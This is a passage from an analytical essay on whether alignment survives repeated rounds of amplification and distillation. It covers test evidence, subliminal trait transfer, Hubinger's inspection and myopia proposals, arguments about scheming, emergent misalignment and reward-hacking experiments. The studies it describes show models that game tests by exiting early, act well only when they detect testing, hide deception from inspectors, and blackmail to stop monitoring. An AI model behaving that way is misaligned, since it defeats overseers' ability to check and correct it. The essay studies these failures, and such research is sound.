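Shared doubt also makes safeguards that back one another up much less reliable. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten. Correlation makes success more likely than multiplication suggests in a chain where every link has to hold, but less likely where one working safeguard is enough. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including iterated amplification, and tentatively concluded that the techniques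 share many failure modes. Anyone who hopes that other safeguards will catch a failed induction should therefore check that those safeguards don't depend on the same theory as the induction.

### What a passed test is worth

So far, no model has been tested. Suppose A[10] has a 0.2 chance of being misaligned and takes a test that 95% of aligned models and 60% of misaligned models would pass. This is a poor test, and passing it is much weaker evidence of alignment than direct verification.

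Suppose 1,000 models are in this position, 800 of them aligned and 200 misaligned, and that 760 of the aligned models and 120 of the misaligned ones pass the test. Of the 880 that pass, 120 are misaligned, so passing lowers a model's chance of being misaligned from 0.2 to 0.136. The useful measure of the test is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an aligned model passes divided by the probability that a misaligned one does. Here it is 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.6.

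If A[10] passes ten such tests and the results are independent for each kind of model, the ratios multiply to about 99 and the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.003, so ten weak tests together provide strong evidence. But if the tests all share one blind spot, so that any model that passes one passes them all, the last nine add no evidence and the chance stays at 0.136, as it was after the first test.

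The situation can be worse than that. Suppose aligned models have an independent 5% chance of failing each test through a random slip, while the 120 misaligned models pass every time because they recognise the tests. After ten tests, about 479 of the aligned models still have a clean record, along with all 120 of the misaligned ones, so the chance of misalignment is back at 0.2, where it started. After twenty tests it is 0.29. A clean record is then slight evidence of misalignment, because aligned models occasionally slip.

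Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found a related effect in conventional software. They examined how little confidence an assessor could justifiably have in a program after testing if its successive runs might not be independent. Unless the assessor starts out confident enough, a long series of failure-free tests eventually lowers that confidence. In some cases, a program that never failed justifies less confidence than one that failed a few times. They also found cases where assuming independence does no harm, so possible correlation should be investigated but is not a reason to dismiss testing.

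If aligned and misaligned models pass a test equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance of misalignment stays at 0.2 however many times a model passes. The complaint that an unchecked induction "adds nothing" is correct only if every possible observation of the rounds is just as probable when they fail as when they work. Santos-Grueiro's example of a model that behaves well only when it detects a test comes close to this for behavioural testing, but the same would have to be true of every other kind of evidence. Being unable to verify a round isn't enough to make the complaint correct, because the first test above verified nothing and still removed about a third of the doubt.

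The sceptics are right that arranging the claims as an induction creates no assurance. An induction isn't an observation, so it has no likelihood ratio, and confidence that all ten rounds worked can't exceed confidence in the least certain round. But the arrangement does determine how far evidence about one round should affect confidence in A[10].

Suppose the earlier theory is 90% likely to be true, and someone runs a test that round one passes 95% of the time if the theory is true and 60% if it is false. A pass raises confidence in the theory to 0.934 and confidence in A[10] from 0.89 to 0.93. If the ten rounds instead had ten unrelated doubts of the same size, a pass would raise confidence in A[10] only from 0.35 to 0.36. One easy test on a small model therefore helps a good deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that one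 theory covers all ten rounds, which itself needs evidence.

### Rounds that repair earlier mistakes

In the chain so far, a misaligned model also never recovers. Christiano hoped that models could recover, because he expected a mostly corrigible model to help people correct its successor. Suppose each round has a 0.01 chance of making an aligned model misaligned and a 0.5 chance of making a misaligned one aligned again. If x is the chance that the current model is misaligned, the chance that the next one is misaligned is 0.5x + 0.01(1 − x).

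The chance of misalignment gets very close to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5), or about 0.02, within ten rounds and stays there however many more follow. Without repair, it would be 0.10 after ten rounds and 0.63 after 100. So a long chain can stay reliable even if individual rounds are not very reliable, as long as repair is much more likely than drift. If repair is only as likely as drift, the chance of misalignment climbs towards one half.

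The figure of 0.02 applies to the latest model. The chance that at least one model in the first 100 rounds was misaligned is still 0.63, with or without repair. If a single misaligned model could do irreversible damage before anyone replaced it, 0.63 is the figure that matters. Engels and colleagues suggest describing such a risk by its half-life. When each round carries a 1% chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control falls to one half after 69 rounds.

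Failures are easiest to repair when they occur at random. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that one day in every million he has an irresistible urge "to watch the world burn". He thinks a large group of his copies could probably reduce this to one day in a billion, because the group would very rarely contain more than one bad member.

The road map example shows how much a majority vote could help. The person asks 124 questions to find a two-road route. Suppose each copy answers wrongly once in 1,000 times and any wrong answer spoils the route. The amplified system then fails about 12% of the time, and a model distilled from it would start the next round with that failure rate. If the person instead asks three copies each question and takes the majority answer, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and the whole search fails about 0.04% of the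 time. That is below a single copy's failure rate of 0.1%, so reliability improves from round to round instead of falling.

Voting works only if the copies make their mistakes independently. Three copies of one model may well give the same wrong answer to the same question, and the vote would then miss the error. Christiano also discusses the harder problem of situations that cause failure, where outvoting an occasional bad copy is no longer enough.

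Misalignment in the model itself is harder to repair, because a misaligned A[n] may be part of the team that judges A[n+1]. Evan Hubinger calls this the recursion problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He suggests having an earlier version of the model that people still trust oversee the later ones. If it finds unacceptable behaviour, it can use binary search to find where the behaviour began, and training can restart from just before that point. For ten rounds, that search takes at most four checks. The method depends on no model learning to deceive the overseer between inspections, and on the overseer being able to recognise the problem, which is the kind of checking the example assumed nobody could do with certainty.

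The repair rate may also fall in later rounds. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that if people revise an evaluator using outputs that it selected earlier, each revision may reinforce its blind spots. A repair rate measured in the first few rounds could then be much too high for the later ones.

There is a little evidence about drift in practice. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful answering. They tracked an index of how far its outputs had moved in meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern. On average the index rose at first and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle. Drift with repair would produce this curve, but so would a model running out of things to change.

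This is weak evidence about alignment, because the index measures outputs, not motives. Sahoo and colleagues also stopped a run when its index crossed a set limit, which helps explain why the averages stayed below it. They also give inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

### Borrowing evidence from earlier rounds

Experimenters can test early rounds much more easily than late ones, so it matters how well a good record in early rounds predicts later ones. A calculation in Hubinger's post shows that after m acceptable trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next n is n/(m + n + 1). This assumes that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand and that all the trials, past and future, are independent draws from the same distribution.

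If each round counts as one trial, ten good rounds leave a 0.48 chance of at least one failure in the next ten. After 1,000 good trials, that chance is 0.01 for the next ten trials but about 0.5 for the next 1,000. Under this rule, a clean record gives good support only for a much shorter run of future trials.

Aircraft makers face the same difficulty, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a way round it. An aircraft type might make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime after only about 1,000 test flights. The tests can't support a prediction that long, but they may support one for the first six months with a small fleet. Those six months can then support a prediction for the next six with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving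 vehicles, in which staged deployment limits the early risk while safe driving makes the cautious predictions less pessimistic.

The aircraft argument also starts with some confidence that the software has no faults at all. For the ten-round chain, suppose that before round one there is a 50% chance that the method never fails, and that otherwise every failure rate is equally likely. Ten good rounds then leave only a 0.04 chance of a failure in the next ten, instead of 0.48. This result depends on the 50%, so if that figure is only a hope, the 0.04 is no better founded. But when a general claim has real support, a short record gives much more assurance, and this is the best reason to think the inductive step is worth stating.

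All these calculations assume that later trials resemble earlier ones. Two aircraft of the same type are nearly identical, but A[11] is a different model from A[10] and does different work. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that if a self-improving system's improvement changes the mechanism that selects future improvements, any guarantee about the old mechanism needs checking again.

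Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much an old system's record can support claims about its replacement. Let pA be the old system's known chance of failing when called on, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new one is no worse. With no other information, the new system's expected chance of failure could be as high as 1 − (1 − pA)c. If pA is 0.001 and c is 0.9, this upper limit is 0.101. Making the old system a thousand times more reliable only lowers it to 0.100. Nearly all of the risk comes from the 10% doubt about whether the new system is no worse, and a longer record for the old system doesn't reduce that doubt.

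They also found that assessors who are certain that the new system is better will be too optimistic if they start from beliefs that were reasonable about the old system and update them on tests of the new one, even though this seems cautious. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the old system failed half the time, and that otherwise it was perfect. Twenty clean tests would practically rule out the bad case. If the new system's bad case is instead one failure in a hundred uses, twenty clean tests reduce its probability only from 10% to about 8%, yet an assessor using the old beliefs would think it had been practically ruled out. Something similar could happen if training removes a model's crude misbehaviour and leaves the rare kind, since the new model would be better but its remaining faults would be harder to catch.

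Old evidence still has some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car with a clean record in winter that must now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. After 200 clean summer trials, the assessor can be at least 84% confident that the car fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. Adding 1,000 clean winter trials raises this to about 90%. The winter record adds as much confidence as roughly 120 extra summer trials would, and extending it brings diminishing gains. The paper keeps the car itself unchanged and leaves software updates for future work. A round of amplification and distillation changes both the model and its tasks, so the example probably overstates what early rounds can show about later ones.

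Early rounds are good evidence about later ones if the two are alike in whatever determines whether alignment survives. Suppose the models up to A[6] can't tell a test from real use, but A[7] can. Six successful rounds then support the claim that training works on models that can't tell the difference, but they barely reduce the doubt about round seven. If the 10% doubt in the earlier example is all about round seven, confidence in A[10] is still 0.89, but no amount of testing on the first six rounds will raise it above 0.90.

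## Two experiments that tested single rounds

Some rounds of training are easy to check, because the models are small and people know what the result should be. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether correct answers survive a round by running the whole loop of amplification and distillation on puzzles with known answers. Since 2025, researchers have studied distillation alone, by giving a model an odd preference and then looking for that preference in another model trained on its output. These later experiments are closer to the inductive step, because they test for dispositions that nobody trains the new model to have.

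### Five puzzles with known answers

In each of the five tasks, the model received a large set of facts and answered questions about them. A hand-written program stood in for the person and split each question into easier ones.

| Task | Question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 64 variables are defined directly or in terms of earlier ones. What is the value of this one? | 6,000 |
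| Permutation powering | A rule sends each of 64 items to another. Where does this item end up after up to 63 applications? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | Every string of six bits has a value of −1, 0 or 1. What is the total for all strings matching a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | 64 points form several separate trees, each with one labelled point. What is the label in this point's tree? | 20,000 |
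| Shortest path | 128 one-way links join 64 points. How many links does the shortest route between these two use? | 24,000 |

In the shortest-path task, which the road map example simplified, routes grow by one link at a time. Suppose the shortest route from x to y passes through a and then b, so it has three links. The program first checks for a direct link from x to y. There is none, so it queries a copy of the model for the first point on the route, and the copy returns a. The program checks that a link runs from x to a, then queries another copy for the distance from a to y. If the result is 2, the program adds 1 and returns 3. A model that is correct on two-link routes can therefore supply the training answers for three-link routes.

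Early in training the copies' suggestions are only guesses, so the program compares two candidates for the first point. The second is sometimes a random neighbour of x. The program has copies estimate how far each candidate is from the destination, and it keeps the closer one. As soon as the model can compare short distances, the program starts choosing good suggestions over bad ones.

To reduce calls to the program, the second model, which imitated the program, produced the training answers with help from copies of the main model. The main model began by answering at random, learned the questions that needed no help, and then learned progressively harder ones.

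This solved all five tasks, though it took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on the true answers.

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues also tracked accuracy separately at five levels of difficulty, which is the closest the experiments come to recording separate rounds. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from the model to produce one of its own. Errors therefore passed from each level to the next, but they stayed small enough for the loop to work.

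The experimenters knew this only because they had the true answers. Training used none of these except basic facts, such as whether a link joins two points. The puzzles became larger once the model matched 85% of the answers in its training data, which came from the amplified system. If the model and the amplified system had agreed on wrong answers, training could have continued as normal.

For the property "gives correct answers", the inductive step held approximately over five levels. The program always split questions correctly, which made this much easier. Christiano and colleagues say that the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. They also point out that the trained model may solve a puzzle in a completely different way from the team it learned from. That difference matters for intent, but not for a distance on a graph, which is right or wrong however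 the model found it.

### A preference that passes through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning. In the standard design, a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues sequences of random-looking numbers. A filter removes any output that contains anything else. The "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

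The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a teacher model that favored cats and 25,800 number sequences. The student named the cat 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to the model's weights, but 3% of the time when they let all the weights change.

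Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data is about. This statement of the theorem comes from *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

A simplified version shows why. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. The teacher's outputs on the training inputs change by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The student then takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, which moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that movement and d is dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|², which can't be negative because it is a sum of squares. The student therefore moves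 partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on these inputs, in which case the student doesn't move.

The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs are about, which is why number sequences can transmit a preference for owls. It requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, because J and d both describe changes from those weights. It covers only one small step and doesn't show how far the student will eventually get.

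Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied what happens over many training steps in a small image classifier. The teacher and student networks each had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three more with no meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student started with the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It still read digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

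The component of each training step that moved the student towards reading digits was tiny, and on about a fifth of the steps it was absent or reversed. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three outputs just as well as before. Two students can therefore copy a teacher equally well on the training data while only one of them gains the teacher's ability to read digits. Measuring how closely A[n+1] reproduces the amplified system's answers would not distinguish two such students.

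### Good traits and bad ones

Subliminal learning is partly good news for iterated amplification. Distillation has to pass on good intentions even for situations the training data doesn't cover, and subliminal learning could do this without anyone testing for those intentions or even being able to define them.

The same mechanism also passes on bad traits. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, made two models less likely to refuse harmful requests, then trained student models on their answers to harmless questions. The students also became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Filtering harmful material out of the training data can't prevent this, because the data contains none.

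The inductive step applies only when the teacher is aligned, so the inheritance of bad traits doesn't refute it. That inheritance matters once an earlier round has failed, because the faithful copying that makes drift less likely also makes repair less likely.

How much of this applies to A[10] depends on how its makers build it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. An instruction to love cats works largely like such a vector, and training on the teacher's numbers installs a similar one in the student. They tested sixteen animals on one model. For four, the vector did not change the original model's preferences, and none of those four preferences transferred to the student.

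Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak. The makers of A[10] can expect some inheritance of this kind if they train it from the same starting model as A[9], but much less if they move to a new and larger network. Also, the teacher in iterated amplification is a person working with many copies of a model. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because the team's answers don't come from a single set of weights close to the student's.

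### Is the effect real?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The add-on's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. The researchers found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

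Feng and colleagues think this pattern came from the choice of learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256. Penalising large weight changes and adding more distinct examples each strengthened transfer in high-rank students. Training all the weights could also transfer the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than training a rank-2 add-on. Calling the transfer an "artifact" therefore seems too strong. The results also complicate the natural precaution of holding a student close to its starting point, because doing so can make it absorb more of a hidden trait.

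Nief and colleagues' other finding, which has held up better, is that the trait often appears only when the prompt at test time matches the one used in training. A student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% without it, compared with 9% before any training.

It is also unclear which traits transfer this way. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found that instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that it failed for more complex biases such as the belief that AI is superior to humans. Wanting to help an operator is surely more complex than a preference for owls. Other ways of changing the teacher have passed on more than animal preferences, as the weakened refusals show, but nobody has shown that all of an assistant's good intent transfers.

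Egan and colleagues have a method for finding an inherited trait that nobody has named. A teacher produces data for several tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the starting model. The copies learn different skills, but the teacher's trait should push them all in much the same direction. The method isolates that common direction so that people can exaggerate it and see what it does. It recovered animal preferences without using a description of them. However, it returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, and its guarantee assumes that the trait isn't useful for the tasks.

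### Ten generations, and a model that stopped refusing

An inductive argument covers a long chain of rounds, but most of these experiments stop after one. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on text about owls and used them as the first teachers. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on number sequences produced by the generation before. When asked to choose an animal, the three teachers mentioned owls every time. The first students mentioned them in 56% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

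This slow decay is mildly reassuring if owls stand for a defect, but it is a failure if they stand for alignment, because the argument needs the good trait to reach A[10] intact. The same applies to Roe and colleagues' finding that traits usually persist or fade. A trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs in which models trained on documents written by their predecessors. That is comforting for sycophancy and misalignment, which were among the traits they tested, but fading would be undesirable for helpfulness.

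Vo and colleagues also found that a trait can be present without showing in a model's behaviour. When they removed the default system prompt, their tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the models' internal activations had still shifted in the teachers' direction on every test prompt. Adding a tenth-generation student's activation shift to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. A tester who looked only at behaviour in that setting would have concluded that the trait was gone. The rates may not be typical, since the researchers picked two of the three teachers for the unusually large share of their output that survived the filter.

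*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the best multi-round test of a safety-relevant property so far. The experiment started with two open models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, that answered all 20 harmful training requests safely. In each round, the model answered a request that came with an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent". It was then trained to give that answer without the cue, and the updated model became the teacher for the next round.

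Qwen3's compliance rate on 440 other harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4's rose from 26% to 94%. The cue "I like Owls" also caused large increases, but a cue telling the model not to help did not. In a more realistic version, a simulated user praised Qwen3's refusals, and compliance still rose as high as 64%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words and that repeated training magnifies the change, but they haven't established this.

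These figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical result. The researchers reported each model at the point in training where it complied most on a validation set, before its answers broke down. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't produce the effect, but a search guided by an already misaligned model found some that did. The rounds were small successive updates to one model and involved no person or team of copies. Complying with a dangerous request also isn't quite a failure of intent alignment, because the model may be trying to do what its user wants.

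The result still counts against one version of the inductive step, which is that a safe model trained on its own safe answers stays safe. A model can become unsafe without any single update making it so, because each update can make it slightly more compliant. The claim "if this model is safe, the next one is too" then looks true at nearly every round, even though the final model is unsafe. The induction treats alignment as something a model either has or lacks. If alignment comes in degrees, the inductive step has to limit the total loss over all the rounds, and showing that no round does noticeable damage is not enough.

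Whether each generation restarts from the original model or continues from the previous one seems to matter a lot. Vo and colleagues restarted every generation and the trait faded, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept updating the same model and small changes built up. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but Roe and colleagues' direct comparison of restarting with continuing supports the same conclusion. The drawback of restarting is that each new model has to get its alignment again, either from the starting model or from the data. Restarting therefore helps most when the starting model already has the property people want to keep.

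### From a round people can check to one they cannot

The refusal experiment refuted the claim that training on safe answers always preserves safety, whatever the model's size, because a failure on one checkable round can refute a general claim. When a checkable round succeeds, it is evidence about later rounds only to the extent that they resemble it.

Experiments like these can, however, identify conditions that people can still check when they can no longer check alignment. Developers will know whether A[10] and A[11] started from the same weights, whether training restarted or continued, and whether the test prompts matched the training prompts. If further experiments showed that alignment reliably survives distillation under some of these conditions, the developers' records would provide some evidence about whether A[11] is aligned. That evidence would cover only distillation, so developers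 would still have to assume that the amplified system built from A[10] was aligned.

They would also need to know whether the same conditions are enough for larger models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated their experiment on six sizes of Qwen3. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly less willing to comply with harmful requests. The increase in compliance then grew with size, reaching 64 percentage points in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. This is partly because the small models were more compliant to begin with and had less room to get worse. But someone able to check only the smallest model would have concluded that the procedure was harmless. Testing several sizes would have revealed the trend, which is a reason to trust the next model, which people can't check, less than the last one they could.

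## Imitative amplification and the evidence from inductive biases

Developers who can't tell whether a new model is aligned might still be able to check a simpler property that rules out the most dangerous kind of misalignment. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) suggested this for a version of iterated amplification. If nobody can check the simpler property either, the remaining evidence is about whether the inductive bias of training favours honest or deceptive models.

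### A chain with inspections

Hubinger calls his version imitative amplification. It repeatedly trains a model M to imitate Amp(M), a person working with M's help. M can answer a fixed share of the questions in the person's place, with much the same result.

If perfect training went on forever, M would answer as a vast tree of people would, each consulting others who consult others. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger hoped that all the optimisation in the tree would come from its people, but he accepted that they might accidentally carry out a misaligned policy. His proposal therefore does not resolve the composition dispute of 2018.

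Real training is finite, so M might match Amp(M) on the training questions while pursuing aims of its own. Hubinger's safeguard is intermittent oversight. Whenever the system that M is imitating changes, Amp(M) inspects M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using tools for looking inside the network and inputs designed to provoke failures. If an inspection finds a problem, the developers can fix it or try another approach. (In a related proposal, M also trains to reduce the inspector's objections.)

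This schedule ensures that the inspector is at least as strong as every system M has learned to imitate. But M can become stronger than those systems by finding a more efficient way to do their work, and the method is practical only if M does. Hubinger also warned that a weaker model might fool a stronger inspector, because hiding deception may be easier than finding it. Inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch deception as it starts, since a model that has begun to deceive may then hide the evidence.

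### Checking for myopia

For these reasons Hubinger thought that detecting deception directly might be too hard. He proposed instead verifying a property that rules out deception and is easier to check, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, rather than for its consequences.

If someone asks M to draft a budget and M is myopic, it works out what the team would write and writes that. A non-myopic M might also consider what would happen after each possible draft, including whether the developers would retrain it. Deceiving an overseer benefits a model only later, so a model that ignores consequences has no reason to do it. Checking for myopia could also give an early warning, because a model that has started to weigh consequences but has not yet thought of deceiving anyone has no reason to hide the change.

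A myopic model can still be badly misaligned, since one that imitates a team with bad aims would reproduce the team's bad plans. But if myopia were verified, passing an ordinary test would be much better evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, because a model that ignores consequences has no incentive to behave well only in tests, the way the model in Santos-Grueiro's example did.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger also points out that oversight need only be guaranteed to work on the models that training could pass through, not on every possible model. It can fail on deceptive models, provided that training never reaches one. This removes much of the force of impossibility proofs like Gumbau Mezquita's, which concern all possible systems. The inductive step becomes a claim about the aligned models that a particular training process can reach.

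Someone then has to know which models the training process can reach, and Hubinger gives examples that inspection could miss. One is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody has publicly factored, so an overseer couldn't construct the input that would expose it. Another is a model that is honest only because it hasn't had enough time or information to see that deception would benefit it. It has nothing to hide now but could become deceptive later. These models matter only if training can produce them, which depends on its inductive biases.

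### Counting the possible schemers

Scheming means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines one form, in which a model performs well in training so that it or other AIs can gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its situation, and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

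One argument for expecting schemers is that many more goals are compatible with doing well in training by scheming than without it. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that does well without scheming needs a goal closely tied to the coins or to the reward. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or almost anything else in the long run, because doing well in training would help it get power to pursue that goal. On this argument, training will probably produce a schemer.

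Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version. He points out that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but people still build cars. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can at least halve the possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps. He finds a "hazy" version more persuasive, though he admits it is informal. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid it.

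In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions and put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. They show that the same reasoning implies that neural networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, a network trained on the sums of 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers for most other pairs, yet the network generalised to new sums. By rewarding failure on new data, Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that fit their training data and fail everywhere else, but ordinary training doesn't find such networks.

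Commenters on the essay replied that nobody should count every possibility equally. Simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so a count that allows for this predicts that the network will learn to add. The remaining dispute is whether such a count still favours bad goals. One commenter thought it clearly did. Another pointed to an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. The agent learned none of the countless strange rules that would also have fitted those episodes.

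Belrose and Pope are right about the strict count. Their examples give much less support to the 0.1% figure, because an adding network cannot scheme. In a model that could scheme, success on new questions would hardly distinguish the two hypotheses (the likelihood ratio would be close to 1), since a schemer would also add correctly.

Their deeper objection is that trained networks probably don't contain separate goals to count. They argue that a network learns many context-dependent habits, and that "goal" is a name people give to the resulting pattern of behaviour. That would undermine the counting of goals. But behaving well until there is a chance to escape is also a pattern of behaviour, and whether training produces it is still an open question.

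### Simplicity and speed

Two further arguments weigh the advantages of scheming against its disadvantages. If training favours simple models, it may favour schemers, because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming and training can settle on a very simple one. Carlsmith tried to estimate how many parameters a simpler goal would save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

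Even that overstates the schemer's advantage. A schemer also needs a concept of honesty in order to fake it, so the only saving comes from directing the model's behaviour at a simpler concept among those it already has. Carlsmith estimates, in another rough calculation, that this saves no more than 50 parameters.

A bias toward fast computation works against schemers, because a schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal and keep checking whether the time has come to act. If it also sabotages its work, it has to keep its cover story consistent. Carlsmith supposes a network that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and a schemer that needs at least ten of them just to decide to play along. That is about 0.1% of the computation, compared with a saving of 0.0001% of the parameters on the more generous estimate. He guesses that the extra computation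 hurts the schemer more than the saved parameters help it.

The comparison is shaky, as Carlsmith himself says, because nobody knows how much computation is equivalent to how many parameters. It also assumes that the model reasons afresh on every input. A model with a memory could store its decision, and ten more steps would make little difference to a model that writes out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, though overseers could at least read that reasoning.

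Imitative amplification could put scheming models at a disadvantage. M has to do quickly what a team did slowly, so it may have little computation to spare. A model that uses some of that computation for private plans should imitate slightly less well. But the same pressure to be efficient could make M stronger than the systems it imitates, and so harder for Amp(M) to inspect.

### What training has produced

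Since 2025, experiments have given more direct evidence about the dispositions that training creates. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and one suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband.

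This effect, called emergent misalignment, didn't appear when the training code was secure. It also didn't appear when the answers contained the same insecure code and only the requests differed, with the user asking for insecure code, for example to teach a class. So in distillation, copying Amp(M)'s answers doesn't by itself determine what broader disposition M will acquire, because that can depend on what the answers imply about whoever gave them.

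The misalignment was also easy to miss in some models. Several seemed unaffected until Betley and colleagues asked them to reply in the form of Python code, which was closer to the training data. But these models were not schemers, since they were openly hostile and showed no sign of pursuing a plan. The result surprised people in the field, so it is evidence that researchers are poor at predicting what training will do. It is weaker evidence that training favours hidden objectives.

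Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the training signal, can have a similar effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by quitting the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

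They had also become more misaligned elsewhere. An automated auditor rated them on eight kinds of bad behaviour, and two further scenarios tested whether they would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Misalignment did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting, kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated. The technique may not be reliable, because an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

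The most troubling result for an inductive argument came when Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model appeared to adopt this view by every test of belief they used. It spoke well of reward hacking, kept this view when challenged, and approved of its own cheating. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its average misalignment score was 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other models.

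Some of the gap existed before the cheating began, because the documents alone made the model more willing to commit blackmail. But the gap remained when the researchers left out the blackmail scenario. Tests before a round of training had therefore suggested the opposite of what the training would do. In this case, the property people confirmed in A[n] did not determine how A[n+1] turned out, which an inductive step requires it to do.

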